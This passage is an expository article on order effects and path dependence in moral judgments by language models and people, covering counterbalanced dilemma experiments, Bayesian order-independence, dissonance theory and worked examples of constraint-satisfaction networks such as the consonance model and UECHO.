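# Order effects and path dependence in how language models weigh conflicting values

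## What an order effect is and when order should not matter

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused by presenting the same considerations in a different order. A consideration is a reason for or against an action, stated in the material the judge is given. Psychologists have long found order effects in people, for instance in mock jurors who read the prosecution's evidence before or after the defense's. Researchers now look for these effects in large language models because users ask the models questions in which two values conflict.

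One such question comes from Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. Someone with a small budget needs a large number of supplies for a local charity event. A dollar store sells them cheaply, but the goods come from sweatshops. Should this person buy them? With one reason on each side, there are two ways to arrange the case:

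- Reason for buying first: the cheap goods will give the event all the supplies it needs; buying them supports unethical labor.
- Reason against buying first: buying the cheap goods supports unethical labor; they will give the event all the supplies it needs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-pro recommended buying the essentials and skipping the rest in the version that gave the reason for buying first. That may be sensible advice, but we can't tell whether order affected it without the answer to the other version.

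Primacy is an order effect in which the earlier consideration counts for more, and recency is one in which the later consideration does. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) report a recency effect. They had 140 undergraduates play the commander of a naval ship and rate, from 0 to 100, their belief that an aircraft on the radar was friendly. The two clues were whether the aircraft was on a commercial air route and whether it gave a friendly response to a warning. The average final rating was 41.9 when a reassuring clue came before a worrying one, and 50.8 when the worrying clue came first. This difference of about nine points disappeared after three blocks of 36 training trials, in which the students could ask for the aircraft's true identity once they had decided.

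A nine-point shift changes a yes-or-no verdict only if it crosses the dividing line. A judge who calls an aircraft friendly above 50 would give different verdicts at 41.9 and 50.8, but the same verdict at 71 and 80. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two presentations of the same case, therefore depends on both how far order moves the judge and how many cases lie near the dividing line.

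Path dependence is broader than an order effect. A judgment is path-dependent if it depends on the judge's intermediate states or judgments, and not only on the total information. Researchers can test for it by giving every judge the considerations in the same order, asking half of them for an interim judgment (a verdict or rating given before they have seen all the considerations), and comparing the two halves' final judgments.

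### Considerations, answer options and steps of judging

Experimenters test order effects in at least three ways. They can swap the order of the considerations, as in the dollar-store case, or of the answer options, printing "do not buy" above "buy". They can also change the steps of judging, by asking for the verdict before the explanation or adding an interim judgment.

Reordering answer options can change a model's answer even on a factual question, where there are no conflicting values to weigh. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives the example of a model that must pick the capital of France from four cities and changes its answer when the cities are reordered. The paper cites work by Zong and colleagues in which reordering the choices took a model from good performance to worse than random guessing. Answer-position bias is the tendency to choose an answer because of its position,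 regardless of its content.

A preference for an answer label is easy to confuse with an order effect on considerations. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), each prompt contained two short descriptions of wrongdoing, labeled Situation 1 and Situation 2, and asked for the number of the worse one. Swapping the descriptions changes both their order and their numbers. If the model then picks the other description, it may favor the number 1, or it may give more weight to whatever came first. The experimenters presented every pair in both orders. This counterbalancing (presenting each item in every order, or in a balanced set of orders) keeps either tendency from favoring one value over another on average, but it does not show which one caused the change.

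Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the steps of judging, among other things, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). Across four models, changes in the procedure flipped more verdicts than any other change they made, while surface noise in the text had comparatively little effect. The procedural changes included order, such as whether the model gave its verdict or its explanation first, but also whether it answered with a fixed label or free-form advice, and where in the prompt the instructions went.

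Results about one kind of reordering do not carry over to the others. A model that always prints "1" has the maximum answer-position bias, but that bias doesn't predict what advice the model would write about the dollar store. Whether the order of considerations matters can also depend on when the judge gives ratings. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence. People who rated the probability of guilt after every piece ended at 67% when the prosecution came last and at 48% when the defense did. People who gave a rating only after each set of four showed no reliable difference. In a second study, 93 people rated the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once, again with no reliable difference (61% against 55%). With roughly 40 to 50 people per order, these null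 results don't rule out a modest effect. Still, anyone who had run only the version with two ratings would have concluded that order hardly matters in this case, even though it shifted the final rating by 19 points in the version with eight.

### The standard of an order-free judgment

For beliefs about facts, probability theory supplies the standard. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is friendly start out even, at 1. A reassuring clue has a ratio of 3 and a worrying clue a ratio of 1/2. Then

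1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

Both orders end at odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. The probability goes from 50% to 75% to 60% if the reassuring clue comes first, and from 50% to 33% to 60% if the worrying clue does. A big swing in the middle is therefore not a sign of an order effect, because only a difference in the final probabilities counts as one.

If two pieces of evidence are connected, the ratio for the later one has to take the earlier one into account. When one witness only repeats what another said, whichever testimony comes second adds nothing, so the product is the same in either order. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (Jacobs, 2025) proves in general that updating a probability distribution on evidence *p* and then *q* gives the same distribution as updating on *q* and then *p*.

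Deciding whether to buy from the dollar store means weighing values, not just estimating a probability. The simplest standard for weighing values is to give each reason a number, positive for buying and negative against, and add the numbers up. If supplying the event weighs +3 and supporting sweatshops weighs −2, the total is +1 and the verdict is to buy, whichever reason comes first. Even small departures from addition can make the verdict depend on the order. The table compares addition with two other rules for the same weights.

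| Rule for combining the reasons | Reason for buying first | Reason against buying first | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weights | +1 | +1 | none |
| Start at 0 and move halfway to the weight of each new reason | −0.25 | +1 | recency |
| Count the second reason at half its weight | +2 | −0.5 | primacy |

Both of the other rules have parallels in published research. The halfway rule is similar to adjusting too much to whatever is new, which Qiao and Lagnado describe as the source of recency. Wang and colleagues discuss a theory that attention fades as the evidence goes on, which would have a similar effect to discounting the second reason. Under both rules, reversing the order flips the verdict even though the weights stay the same.

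A judge who adds up the considerations will reach the same verdict in any order, but adding is not the only way to do so. A judge could also refuse to buy from sweatshops whatever the benefit, or let some reasons strengthen or weaken others. The standard requires only that the verdict depend on which considerations there are, not on their sequence.

Tennant and colleagues defend the standard for moral questions by comparing it to arithmetic. If a model gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3, we know it has failed at arithmetic without inspecting its reasoning. The test is appealing because people can apply it without agreeing on the right verdict. But it doesn't check whether the verdict is right, so a model that recommended buying in every case would pass.

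Unlike a sum, a dilemma may have no right answer. If the two reasons are evenly matched, it seems a judge may choose differently on two occasions without contradiction. But an indifferent judge should choose to buy about equally often in both orders. A consistent tendency to favor whichever reason came last still needs an explanation.

### When order may matter

The order of statements sometimes carries information. In an example from Jacobs, "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" suggests that Bob is kind. The reverse order makes Bob look worse, since his visit may have caused the illness. Readers who assume that sentences follow the order of events will reasonably draw different conclusions from the two versions.

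Speakers also choose where to put their best argument. Igou and Bless report three studies in *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003) in which people expected the most important arguments to come at a particular point in a message, and arguments at that point influenced them most. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave people reason to think the expectation did not apply. Their follow-up, *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007), found that the position of the arguments affected persuasion by changing how important people thought they were. A listener who infers that a speaker has saved the decisive point for last is treating the order as evidence, which is consistent with Bayes' rule because reversing the arguments then changes the total information.

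This makes experiments on language models harder to interpret. Tennant and colleagues note that a user who brings up a new consideration in a later message may be trying to persuade the model to change its answer. A model that gives the later reason extra weight could be responding to that hint about what the user wants, which is different from losing track of the earlier reason. Whether it should respond to the hint is a separate question.

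Later facts can also override earlier reasons. Tennant and colleagues use the case of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. The promise was a good reason to go, but it is no longer enough, so the person should change their decision. The order of the two facts still shouldn't matter, because someone who hears of the emergency first and remembers the promise afterward should also go to the child. Corrections are an exception. If the friend writes "I can't come" and then "I can come after all", the later message replaces the earlier one, so reversing them changes whether the friend can come.

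Jacobs raises a different doubt, about whether people want AI judgment to be independent of order. Human minds are sensitive to order, so tools meant to behave like humans would have to be too. This argument holds for a system meant to imitate people, but it is much weaker for one that gives advice, because users have no reason to want an answer that depends on which consideration came to mind first.

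### How a language model receives a conversation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most current models, a "causal mask" lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the first reason in the dollar-store case without access to the second, but processes the second with access to the first. Most models also encode each token's position, though Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that the mask alone is enough to recover the tokens' order. This design allows order effects but doesn't make them inevitable, since training might teach a model to ignore the order of reasons.

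A model needs word order to tell "Paris is great and London is awful" from "London is great and Paris is awful." Egressy and Stühmer's method keeps word order within each answer option, but starts numbering positions at the same point for every option and prevents the model from using one option when processing another. They prove that the output then cannot depend on the order of the options. They tested five fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work for reasons in a dilemma.

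A conversation reaches the model as one such sequence. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developers' guide to its Claude models, the interface ordinarily keeps no memory between requests, so the developer sends the whole history every time, including the model's earlier replies. (A beta feature stores the history for a short while.) A developer or experimenter can also write those replies themselves. When two reasons arrive in separate messages, the reply to the first becomes part of the input for the second. That reply may already have favored one side, or suggested borrowing the supplies instead, so the two orders can differ in content as well as sequence. Path dependence can therefore arise through the earlier replies, which anyone can read.

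The same input can also produce different answers. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that outputs vary even at "temperature 0", the setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of that variation to processing one user's request in a batch with other users' requests. The size of the batch changes how the computer groups long sums, and because computers round as they add, a different grouping can give a slightly different total. Occasionally the difference changes which token is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer. Researchers can therefore seldom assume that repeat disagreement, the share of cases in which the verdict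 differs when the identical prompt is run twice, is zero. An experiment that runs each order only once will count some of this disagreement as an order effect.

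## The consonance network and how it resolves conflict

Cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, describes how people respond when two of their cognitions conflict. A cognition is anything a person believes, feels or knows, including knowledge of their own behavior. Two cognitions are dissonant if, considering only those two, one follows from the opposite of the other. For example, "I told someone the work was fun" would follow from having enjoyed the work, so it is dissonant with "the work bored me". According to the theory, dissonance is unpleasant and people try to reduce it, usually by changing whichever cognition is easier to change.

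### The $1 and $20 experiment

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the theory on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some students $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group did not tell this lie. Afterward an interviewer, who did not know which group a student was in, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5.

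The control group's average was −0.45, the $20 group's was −0.05, and the $1 group's was +1.35. The students who were paid less for the lie came closer to believing it. Festinger and Carlsmith argue that $20, unlike $1, is a good reason to lie. In their account, total dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with the lie and C is the sum of everything that fits it. If the boredom counts for 4 and the payment for either 1 or 12 (invented numbers), the ratio is 0.8 for the small payment and 0.25 for the large one. The students couldn't take the lie back, so those with the higher ratio revised their opinion of the tasks.

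Another explanation is that the $1 students worked harder at the lie and so convinced themselves it was true. Festinger and Carlsmith had recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored the $20 students slightly higher on all five measures of effort and persuasiveness. These ratings count against the explanation, but the experiment was small, with 20 students per group after the experimenters dropped seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, mostly for being suspicious or not going along with the request. The difference between the two paid groups was significant at the .03 level.

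Many later experiments had people write an essay against their own views and varied how free they felt to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change under high choice, because someone with little choice has an excuse for writing the essay. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) found no significant difference in attitude change between high and low choice, but people who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. This second result fits dissonance theory, but it also fits the idea that people persuade themselves by thinking up arguments.

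### Units, weights and consonance

Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, turned cognitive dissonance theory into a computer model. Their "consonance model" is a constraint-satisfaction network, a set of linked units that each represent a belief or attitude. Each unit has an activation, a number for how strongly the person holds that belief or attitude. The units change one another's activations until they fit together as well as they can.

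Every cognition has two units, one for its positive side and one for its negative side, and the person's attitude is the positive unit's activation minus the negative unit's. An attitude of 0 can mean that the person is ambivalent, with both activations at 0.4 for example, or has no feelings about the matter, with both at 0. Activations range from 0 to 1 for positive units and from 0 to 0.5 for negative units.

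The links between units have weights from −1 to +1, with a default size of 0.5. When one cognition supports another, positive weights link their two positive units and their two negative units, and negative weights link the positive unit of each to the negative unit of the other. If the cognitions conflict, all these signs reverse. A negative weight also links the positive and negative units of each cognition.

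Consonance measures how well the activations fit the weights. In Shultz and Lepper's *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, it is the sum over all pairs of units *i* and *j*:

consonance = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij a_i a_j

Here w_ij is the weight between the two units, and a_i and a_j are their activations. A pair of active units adds to the sum if the weight between them is positive and subtracts from it if the weight is negative. Dissonance is this sum without the links from units to themselves, negated and divided by the number of relations among the cognitions.

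The network settles by updating one unit at a time. The program first computes the unit's net input:

net_i = resist_i × Σ_j w_ij a_j

It then applies one of two rules:

- If net_i is zero or more, the new activation is a_i + net_i × (ceiling − a_i).
- If net_i is negative, the new activation is a_i + net_i × (a_i − floor).

Both rules make the steps smaller as a unit approaches its limit. Each unit also has a link of −0.5 to itself, which stops it from reaching the ceiling. Shultz and Lepper justify this link in an earlier paper, *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena* (1992), by pointing out that the events in most dissonance experiments don't matter much to the participants.

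The multiplier resist_i is confusingly named, because a larger value means the unit changes more easily. Shultz and Lepper set it to 0.5 for attitudes and 0.01 for things that are hard to change, such as an act already done. The same pressure therefore moves an attitude 50 times as far as an act.

### Two cycles by hand

In one example, a person opposes pardoning former President Richard Nixon but has agreed, under high choice, to write an essay in favor of a pardon. Shultz and Lepper start the attitude at −0.5 and the essay at +0.5, so the attitude's negative unit and the essay's positive unit start at 0.5, and the other two units start at 0. Favoring the pardon would lead someone to write for it, so the weight between the two positive units is +0.5.

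A cycle has as many updates as there are units, four in this case. The program picks the units at random, but when calculating by hand it is simpler to update each unit once, starting with the attitude.

1. The attitude's negative unit receives −0.5 × 0.5 from itself and −0.5 × 0.5 from the essay's positive unit, a total of −0.5. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a net input of −0.25, so the activation falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375.
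2. The attitude's positive unit receives −0.5 × 0.375 from its partner and +0.5 × 0.5 from the essay's positive unit, a total of 0.0625. The net input is about 0.031, and the activation rises from 0 to 0.031.
3. The essay's positive unit receives about −0.42 in all, but its multiplier is 0.01, so it only falls from 0.5 to 0.498.
4. The essay's negative unit has a negative net input and is already at the floor, so it stays at 0.

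The second cycle repeats these steps with the new activations. The table gives the results, along with the state after 30 cycles.

| | Attitude, negative unit | Attitude, positive unit | Attitude | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.50 | +0.500 |
| After cycle 1 | 0.375 | 0.031 | −0.34 | +0.498 |
| After cycle 2 | 0.290 | 0.074 | −0.22 | +0.496 |
| After cycle 30 | 0.000 | 0.477 | +0.48 | +0.486 |

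The attitude crosses zero in the fifth cycle and ends almost equal to the essay's value, which has hardly changed. The person now favors the pardon about as strongly as they once opposed it. Under low choice, the weight between attitude and essay is 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the first cycle moves the attitude only to about −0.43, and most of that movement comes from the self-connection.

### Why consonance rises, and where it stops

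Suppose one unit changes by an amount Δ while the others stay as they are, and let S be the weighted sum of activations coming into it. If the weights are symmetric, meaning that w_ij = w_ji, total consonance changes by

2ΔS + w_ii Δ²

where w_ii is the self-connection. Both update rules move a unit in the direction of its input, so Δ and S have the same sign and the first term can't be negative. The second term is negative, since w_ii is −0.5, but it is too small to matter. With a multiplier of at most 0.5 and a range of at most 1, Δ is never more than half the size of S. The first term is therefore at least 4Δ², and the second takes away only 0.5Δ². Consonance rises or stays the same at every step. In the Nixon example it goes from −0.50 to −0.38 to −0.30 over the first two cycles and ends near 0, where the self-connections cancel out what the agreement between attitude and essay adds.

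Shultz and Lepper's own simulations don't quite meet this condition. Shultz and Lepper vary the weights at random to reflect differences between people, so w_ij and w_ji are no longer equal. They acknowledge that the random weights and the self-connections remove the mathematical guarantee that a network will maximize consonance, but they consider psychological plausibility more important.

Even with symmetric weights, a network whose consonance never falls may not reach the highest consonance possible. It stops when no single update would change anything, and several states may meet that condition. The one it reaches can depend on where it started. If the essay in the example had opposed the pardon and the weights had been the same, the attitude would have stayed negative.

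The outcome can also depend on the order in which the program updates the units. Suppose the essay were as easy to change as the attitude, with a multiplier of 0.5, so that the two cognitions started in an even conflict. Updating the attitude's units first in every cycle leaves both cognitions slightly positive, whereas updating the essay's units first leaves both slightly negative. This is path dependence in the strict sense, because the starting activations and weights are identical. The update order is random in the consonance model and is unrelated to the order in which a person hears arguments.

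### What the model predicts about order

All the cognitions are in the network from the first cycle. *The consonance model of dissonance reduction* (Shultz and Lepper, 1998) describes the process as a "simultaneous adjustment of beliefs and attitudes". The model therefore makes no direct prediction about the order of arguments. In the dollar-store case, the cheap supplies and the sweatshop labor would each have units from the start, so both versions of the question would produce the same network. To get an order effect, a modeler has to add something, such as a step where the network settles on one consideration before the next arrives.

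The model predicts that an act already committed will stay fixed while attitudes change to fit it. If someone has already bought the supplies, the purchase has a multiplier of 0.01 and their opinions about sweatshops have a multiplier of 0.5, so the opinions change more easily and should become milder. Someone who is still deciding has no completed act for their opinions to fit. Shultz and Lepper describe re-evaluating attitudes as a way of coping with behavior that can't be undone.

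This prediction is partly assumed. The act resists change because the modelers set its multiplier to 0.01, and the example with equal multipliers shows how much the result depends on that choice. Shultz and Lepper suggest that a more complete model would produce this resistance through links to many other beliefs. Until someone builds one, anyone applying the model to a new case must decide in advance which cognitions are hard to change.

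The modeler also chooses the starting values. Constraint-satisfaction programs usually start every unit at zero and let outside inputs build up the activations. When Shultz and Lepper tried this, consonance rose gradually and the network never showed any dissonance. So they had to start the network with the conflict already in place, as it is for someone who has just agreed to write the essay.

### The test with arousing drugs

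The Nixon example comes from a 1978 experiment by Cooper, Zanna and Taves, who wanted to know whether dissonance needs physical arousal. Participants who opposed a pardon wrote an essay in favor of one, with either high or low choice about whether to write it. All believed they had just taken a placebo, but some had taken phenobarbital, a sedative, or amphetamine, a stimulant. In the placebo group, participants with high choice shifted their attitudes further toward the essay's position than those with low choice. The sedative nearly eliminated attitude change, while the stimulant increased it, even among participants with low choice.

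Shultz and Lepper represented the drugs with one number that multiplied all the starting activations and weights: 1 for the placebo, 0.5 for the sedative and 1.5 for the stimulant. They ran 20 networks in each of the six conditions. Each network ran for 30 cycles, with slightly different settings and a different random sequence of updates. The simulated attitudes followed the human pattern, and a contrast based on the human results accounted for 89% of the variance between conditions. The results held when the random variation in the settings was much larger.

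This shows that the model can reproduce the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the model is right. Shultz and Lepper knew the human results when they designed the simulation, and the drug multiplier was new. The high statistical significance adds little, because a modeler can always run more networks. The multilab replication also raises doubts about whether choice has much effect on people's attitudes. If it doesn't, a model that turns choice into a fivefold difference in weight may be reproducing an effect that doesn't exist.

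Better evidence comes from a prediction the network made in advance. In simulations of a hard choice between two unattractive options, the chosen option rose a lot in value. Traditional dissonance theory predicts only that the chosen and rejected options will move apart in value. Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper (1999), in *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited*, had 13-year-olds choose among posters and found the large rise that the simulations had predicted.

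### The dispute over learning

In the consonance model, activations change but weights stay fixed, so the network has no lasting record of a new attitude. Van Overwalle and Jordens objected in 2002 that such models cover attitude change during an experiment but not long-term change. In their 1992 paper, Shultz and Lepper had defended the lack of learning, arguing that people enter a dissonance experiment with what they have already learned and have little new to learn from it except how they feel about something.

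Van Overwalle and Jordens proposed a feedforward network, in which activation runs one way, from inputs such as the task and the payment to outputs such as behavior and feeling. The network learns by the delta rule, which adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the output and a target. They treat dissonance reduction as similar to working out the cause of one's own behavior. According to *Cognitive Dissonance and Affect* (2005), the model also implies that positive feelings strengthen the attitudes that come from behavior and negative feelings weaken them.

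Read and Monroe (2007), in *Modeling Cognitive Dissonance Using a Recurrent Neural Network Model with Learning*, agree that a model needs learning but argue that Van Overwalle and Jordens's model doesn't explain how behavior changes the attitude. Activation in that model can't run backward from the behavior to the attitude, so Van Overwalle and Jordens supplied the new attitude as a target during training. In a real experiment, participants know only what they did, and nobody tells them how they feel about the task.

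Read and Monroe's alternative is a recurrent network, in which activation also runs backward. For the $1 condition, it has units for the task, the payment, positive and negative evaluations of the task, and two behaviors, saying the task was interesting and saying it was boring. They first trained the network to expect that someone with a low payment would say "boring". Then, five times, they turned on the unit for "interesting", let the network settle and updated the weights. The learning rule compares the network's activations with and without the actual behavior and changes the weights to shrink the difference. They never supplied an evaluation of the task.

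Across ten simulations, the average positive evaluation rose from .26 to .34 and the negative one fell from .72 to .66. This supports Read and Monroe's main point, that feedback from the behavior alone can change the evaluation. But the change is small, and the simulated participant still dislikes the task, whereas the students who received $1 rated it above the neutral point. The consonance network has the opposite problem in the Nixon example, where the attitude ends up almost equal to the act. None of these numbers are forecasts of how far a real attitude will move.

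### Coherence shifts in people reaching a verdict

In a constraint-satisfaction network, an argument and the verdict it favors support each other, so a slight preference for one verdict strengthens the arguments for it, which strengthen the verdict further. This can happen before a decision, whereas Festinger held that dissonance arises only after a decision and that people weigh the alternatives impartially until then.

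In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) looked for this in 54 undergraduates who judged a fictional lawsuit. Quest, a software company, had gone bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posted a negative message about it online, and the company sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper (which libel law covers) or a telephone system (which it does not). The students rated claims about these points twice, first in unrelated contexts before hearing of the case and again after giving a verdict. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 to +5, where higher numbers favor Quest.

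The main analysis leaves out six students who changed sides. Of the other 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before the case, the two groups' average ratings were close, at 0.37 and −0.20. After the verdict they were 1.42 and −1.56. The separate ratings also came to agree. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, two were significantly positive before the case and 20 were afterward. Holyoak and Simon call this change in the ratings a coherence shift. Three-quarters of the students gave their confidence as 4 or 5 out of 5, even though the group was almost evenly split.

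In a follow-up, *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) tested whether the shift depends on making a decision. Some participants expected to act as judges. Others expected only to memorize the case, explain it to another student or wait for more information. The table shows the gap in average ratings between those who eventually decided for Quest and those who decided for Smith.

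| Task while reading the case | Before the case | After reading, before the verdict | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to judge (47 people) | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize (120 people) | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge, explain or wait for more (157 people) | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Most of the shift came before the verdict, and it was about as large among people who did not know they would have to give one. In the study in the first row, stating a preliminary leaning before or after rating the arguments also made no difference. These results go against Festinger's view that the re-evaluation happens only after a decision.

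The tables and averages don't by themselves show that the verdict changes how people judge the arguments, because they sort people by the verdict they eventually gave, and anyone who found Quest's arguments stronger after reading the case would naturally decide for Quest. Holyoak and Simon addressed this in their third experiment by randomly assigning 64 people to read that Smith had either an honest or an unscrupulous past. Of those who read about the unscrupulous Smith, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the honest one. Opinions on other points shifted too, with the first group more inclined to think that the message was unfounded and that it had caused the bankruptcy.

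The differences on those two points may arise simply because people trust a dishonest man's defense less. Smith's character has no such bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper or should be regulated, and the differences on these points were not significant (p = .12 and p = .28). Holyoak and Simon also compared statistical models of the whole pattern. Models in which Smith's past directly affected only the question of motive, and the effect spread from there through the verdict, fitted better than those in which his past directly affected several arguments. The evidence that coherence spreads between unrelated arguments is therefore fairly good, but less direct than the evidence that ratings shift.

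To show that a network could produce such shifts, Holyoak and Simon simulated one student. They first let the network settle for 50 cycles with almost no links between the arguments, which gave the student weak, unconnected opinions. They then added links of 0.10 between each argument and the verdict it supported, along with negative links between rivals, and let the network settle for another 50 cycles from that state. The verdict for Smith ended with an activation of 0.92, and the student accepted every argument on Smith's side. Smith's only initial advantage was the student's slightly stronger dislike of internet regulation. Because the updates were partly random, other runs of the same network ended in a verdict for Quest, with every argument judged the opposite way.

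The first experiment also tested for the kind of path dependence described earlier. After reading the case, 30 of the students gave an interim judgment, with a preliminary leaning and a full set of ratings, before reaching a verdict. The other 24 went straight to the verdict. The two groups did not differ significantly in their verdicts or final ratings. However, the students had already seen all the arguments when they gave the interim judgment, so it could not affect how they read anything new. The six students excluded from the main analysis were the ones whose final verdict differed from their interim leaning.

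These experiments also do not show whether the side that spoke first had an advantage. Both papers counterbalanced the order of Quest's and Smith's arguments and report results for the two orders combined.

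## What dissonance networks predict when considerations arrive one by one

To predict an order effect with the consonance network, a modeler must add a way for considerations to arrive one at a time. The modeler must also decide whether an earlier consideration keeps its full force when the next one arrives, and whether the network continues from the state it has settled into or starts afresh. Depending on these decisions, the same kind of network can produce recency, primacy or no order effect.

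### A network with one unit

A network with a single unit is enough to show this. It is a toy example, not a published model. The unit's activation *x* stands for a judge's leaning in the dollar-store case, from −1 (don't buy) to +1 (buy). The network settles by computing the right-hand side of this equation over and over, each time using the result as the new *x*:

x = tanh(Jx + h)

The S-shaped function tanh keeps *x* between −1 and +1. The input *h* is the sum of the reasons that have arrived so far, with +0.5 for the reason to buy and −0.5 for the reason not to. *J* is how strongly a leaning supports itself, and it represents the mutual support between a verdict and its arguments in larger networks.

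Suppose *J* is 0.5 and *x* starts at 0. The reason to buy moves *x* to 0.69. When the reason not to buy arrives, the two inputs cancel and *x* falls to 0.33, then 0.16, then 0.08, and eventually to 0. The reverse order also ends at 0.

If *J* is 1.5, the reason for buying moves *x* to 0.96. The second reason again cancels the first, but *x* falls only to 0.89, then 0.87, and settles at 0.86. If the reasons arrive in the reverse order, *x* settles at −0.86. The judge ends up firmly on the side of whichever reason came first, even though the two are evenly balanced. Each of these final values is an attractor, a state that a network moves toward and then stays in. According to *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025), networks with feedback loops support attractors, which can keep neural activity going in working memory.

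So far both reasons have kept their full strength. The table also shows what happens if the older reason weakens when the newer one arrives.

| Self-support *J* | Strength of the older reason | Reason for buying first | Reason against buying first | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | −0.36 | +0.36 | recency |
| 1.5 | 100% | +0.86 | −0.86 | primacy |
| 1.5 | 60% | +0.65 | −0.65 | primacy |
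| 1.5 | 50% | −0.93 | +0.93 | recency |

The last two rows differ only slightly in their assumptions but have opposite outcomes. When *J* is 1.5, a leaning toward buying persists as long as the total input stays above about −0.21. If the older reason fades to 60%, the total is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the leaning just persists. If it fades to 50%, the total is −0.25, and the leaning reverses. The outcome changes at about 58.5%, so a modeler who doesn't know the rate of fading to within a few percentage points may be unable to predict even the direction of the effect.

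The same threshold limits order effects to close cases. Suppose *J* is 1.5 and both reasons keep their full strength, but the reason against buying is stronger, at −0.7. The network still ends on the side that came first, at +0.65 if that was the reason for buying and −0.92 if it was the reason against. When the reason against is −0.8, the network ends at −0.94 in both orders.

If both evenly matched reasons arrive at once, the input is zero from the start and *x* stays at 0. When *J* is 1.5, this balance is unstable, so even the slightest disturbance will tip the network toward one side, but the order of the reasons doesn't affect which side.

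Published models show a similar competition between fading and self-support. In the leaky competing accumulator, a model of decisions about a stream of evidence, each option gathers evidence, loses some of it over time (the leak) and suppresses its rival. *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* explains that this model gives primacy if the suppression is stronger than the leak, recency if the leak is stronger, and equal weighting if they match. *J* also has a counterpart in research on attitudes. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) treats an attitude as a network and its strength as how tightly the network's units are connected.

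### From ECHO to UECHO

The best-known constraint-satisfaction model of reasoning is ECHO, which the philosopher Paul Thagard published in 1989. Its units stand for pieces of evidence and hypotheses that might explain them. Positive links join a hypothesis to the evidence it explains, and negative links join rival hypotheses. A special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, feeds activation to every piece of evidence. Hagmayer and Kostopoulou (2013) give ECHO's update rule in *A Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction Model of Information Distortion in Diagnostic Reasoning*. A unit first loses a fixed fraction of its activation and then moves toward its upper or lower limit in proportion to its net input, much as in the consonance model. ECHO's measure of fit, called harmony, is the same kind of sum as consonance.

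ECHO receives all the evidence at once, and a modeler has to build a new network to add an observation. *UEcho* (Wang, Johnson and Zhang, 1998) introduced a version that can handle sequences. This program, also written UECHO, contains every possible observation from the start but connects each one to the evidence unit only when it arrives. Older observations stay connected, but more weakly. The network starts afresh at each step, so the past affects it only through these weakened connections.

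Letting older connections fade makes recency easy to produce, because the newest observation then has the strongest connection. But fading is an added assumption that coherence doesn't require. It's also unclear what fading represents in people. Wang and colleagues discuss an early theory that order effects come from forgetting, but they also cite later work by Anderson and Hubert (1963), in which people's beliefs were largely independent of what they could recall. If that is right, a consideration can lose influence even when the judge still remembers it.

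### Carrying over a judgment or fading the input

An alternative to fading is to keep the network's activations from one step to the next, so that it processes each new observation starting from the interpretation it has already reached. Mehlhorn and Jahn (2009), in *Modeling sequential information integration with parallel constraint satisfaction*, compared the two approaches using data from people who diagnosed patients after a fictional chemical accident.

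The participants first learned which symptoms each of nine chemicals causes. They then saw a patient's symptoms one at a time and named the chemical responsible. At some point in each trial a letter appeared, and they decided as fast as possible whether it was the name of a chemical. A quick response suggests that the chemical is active in memory, so the experimenters could track explanations without asking for an interim judgment. In coherent trials every symptom fitted the initial explanation, while in incoherent trials the first two symptoms suggested one chemical and the later ones another.

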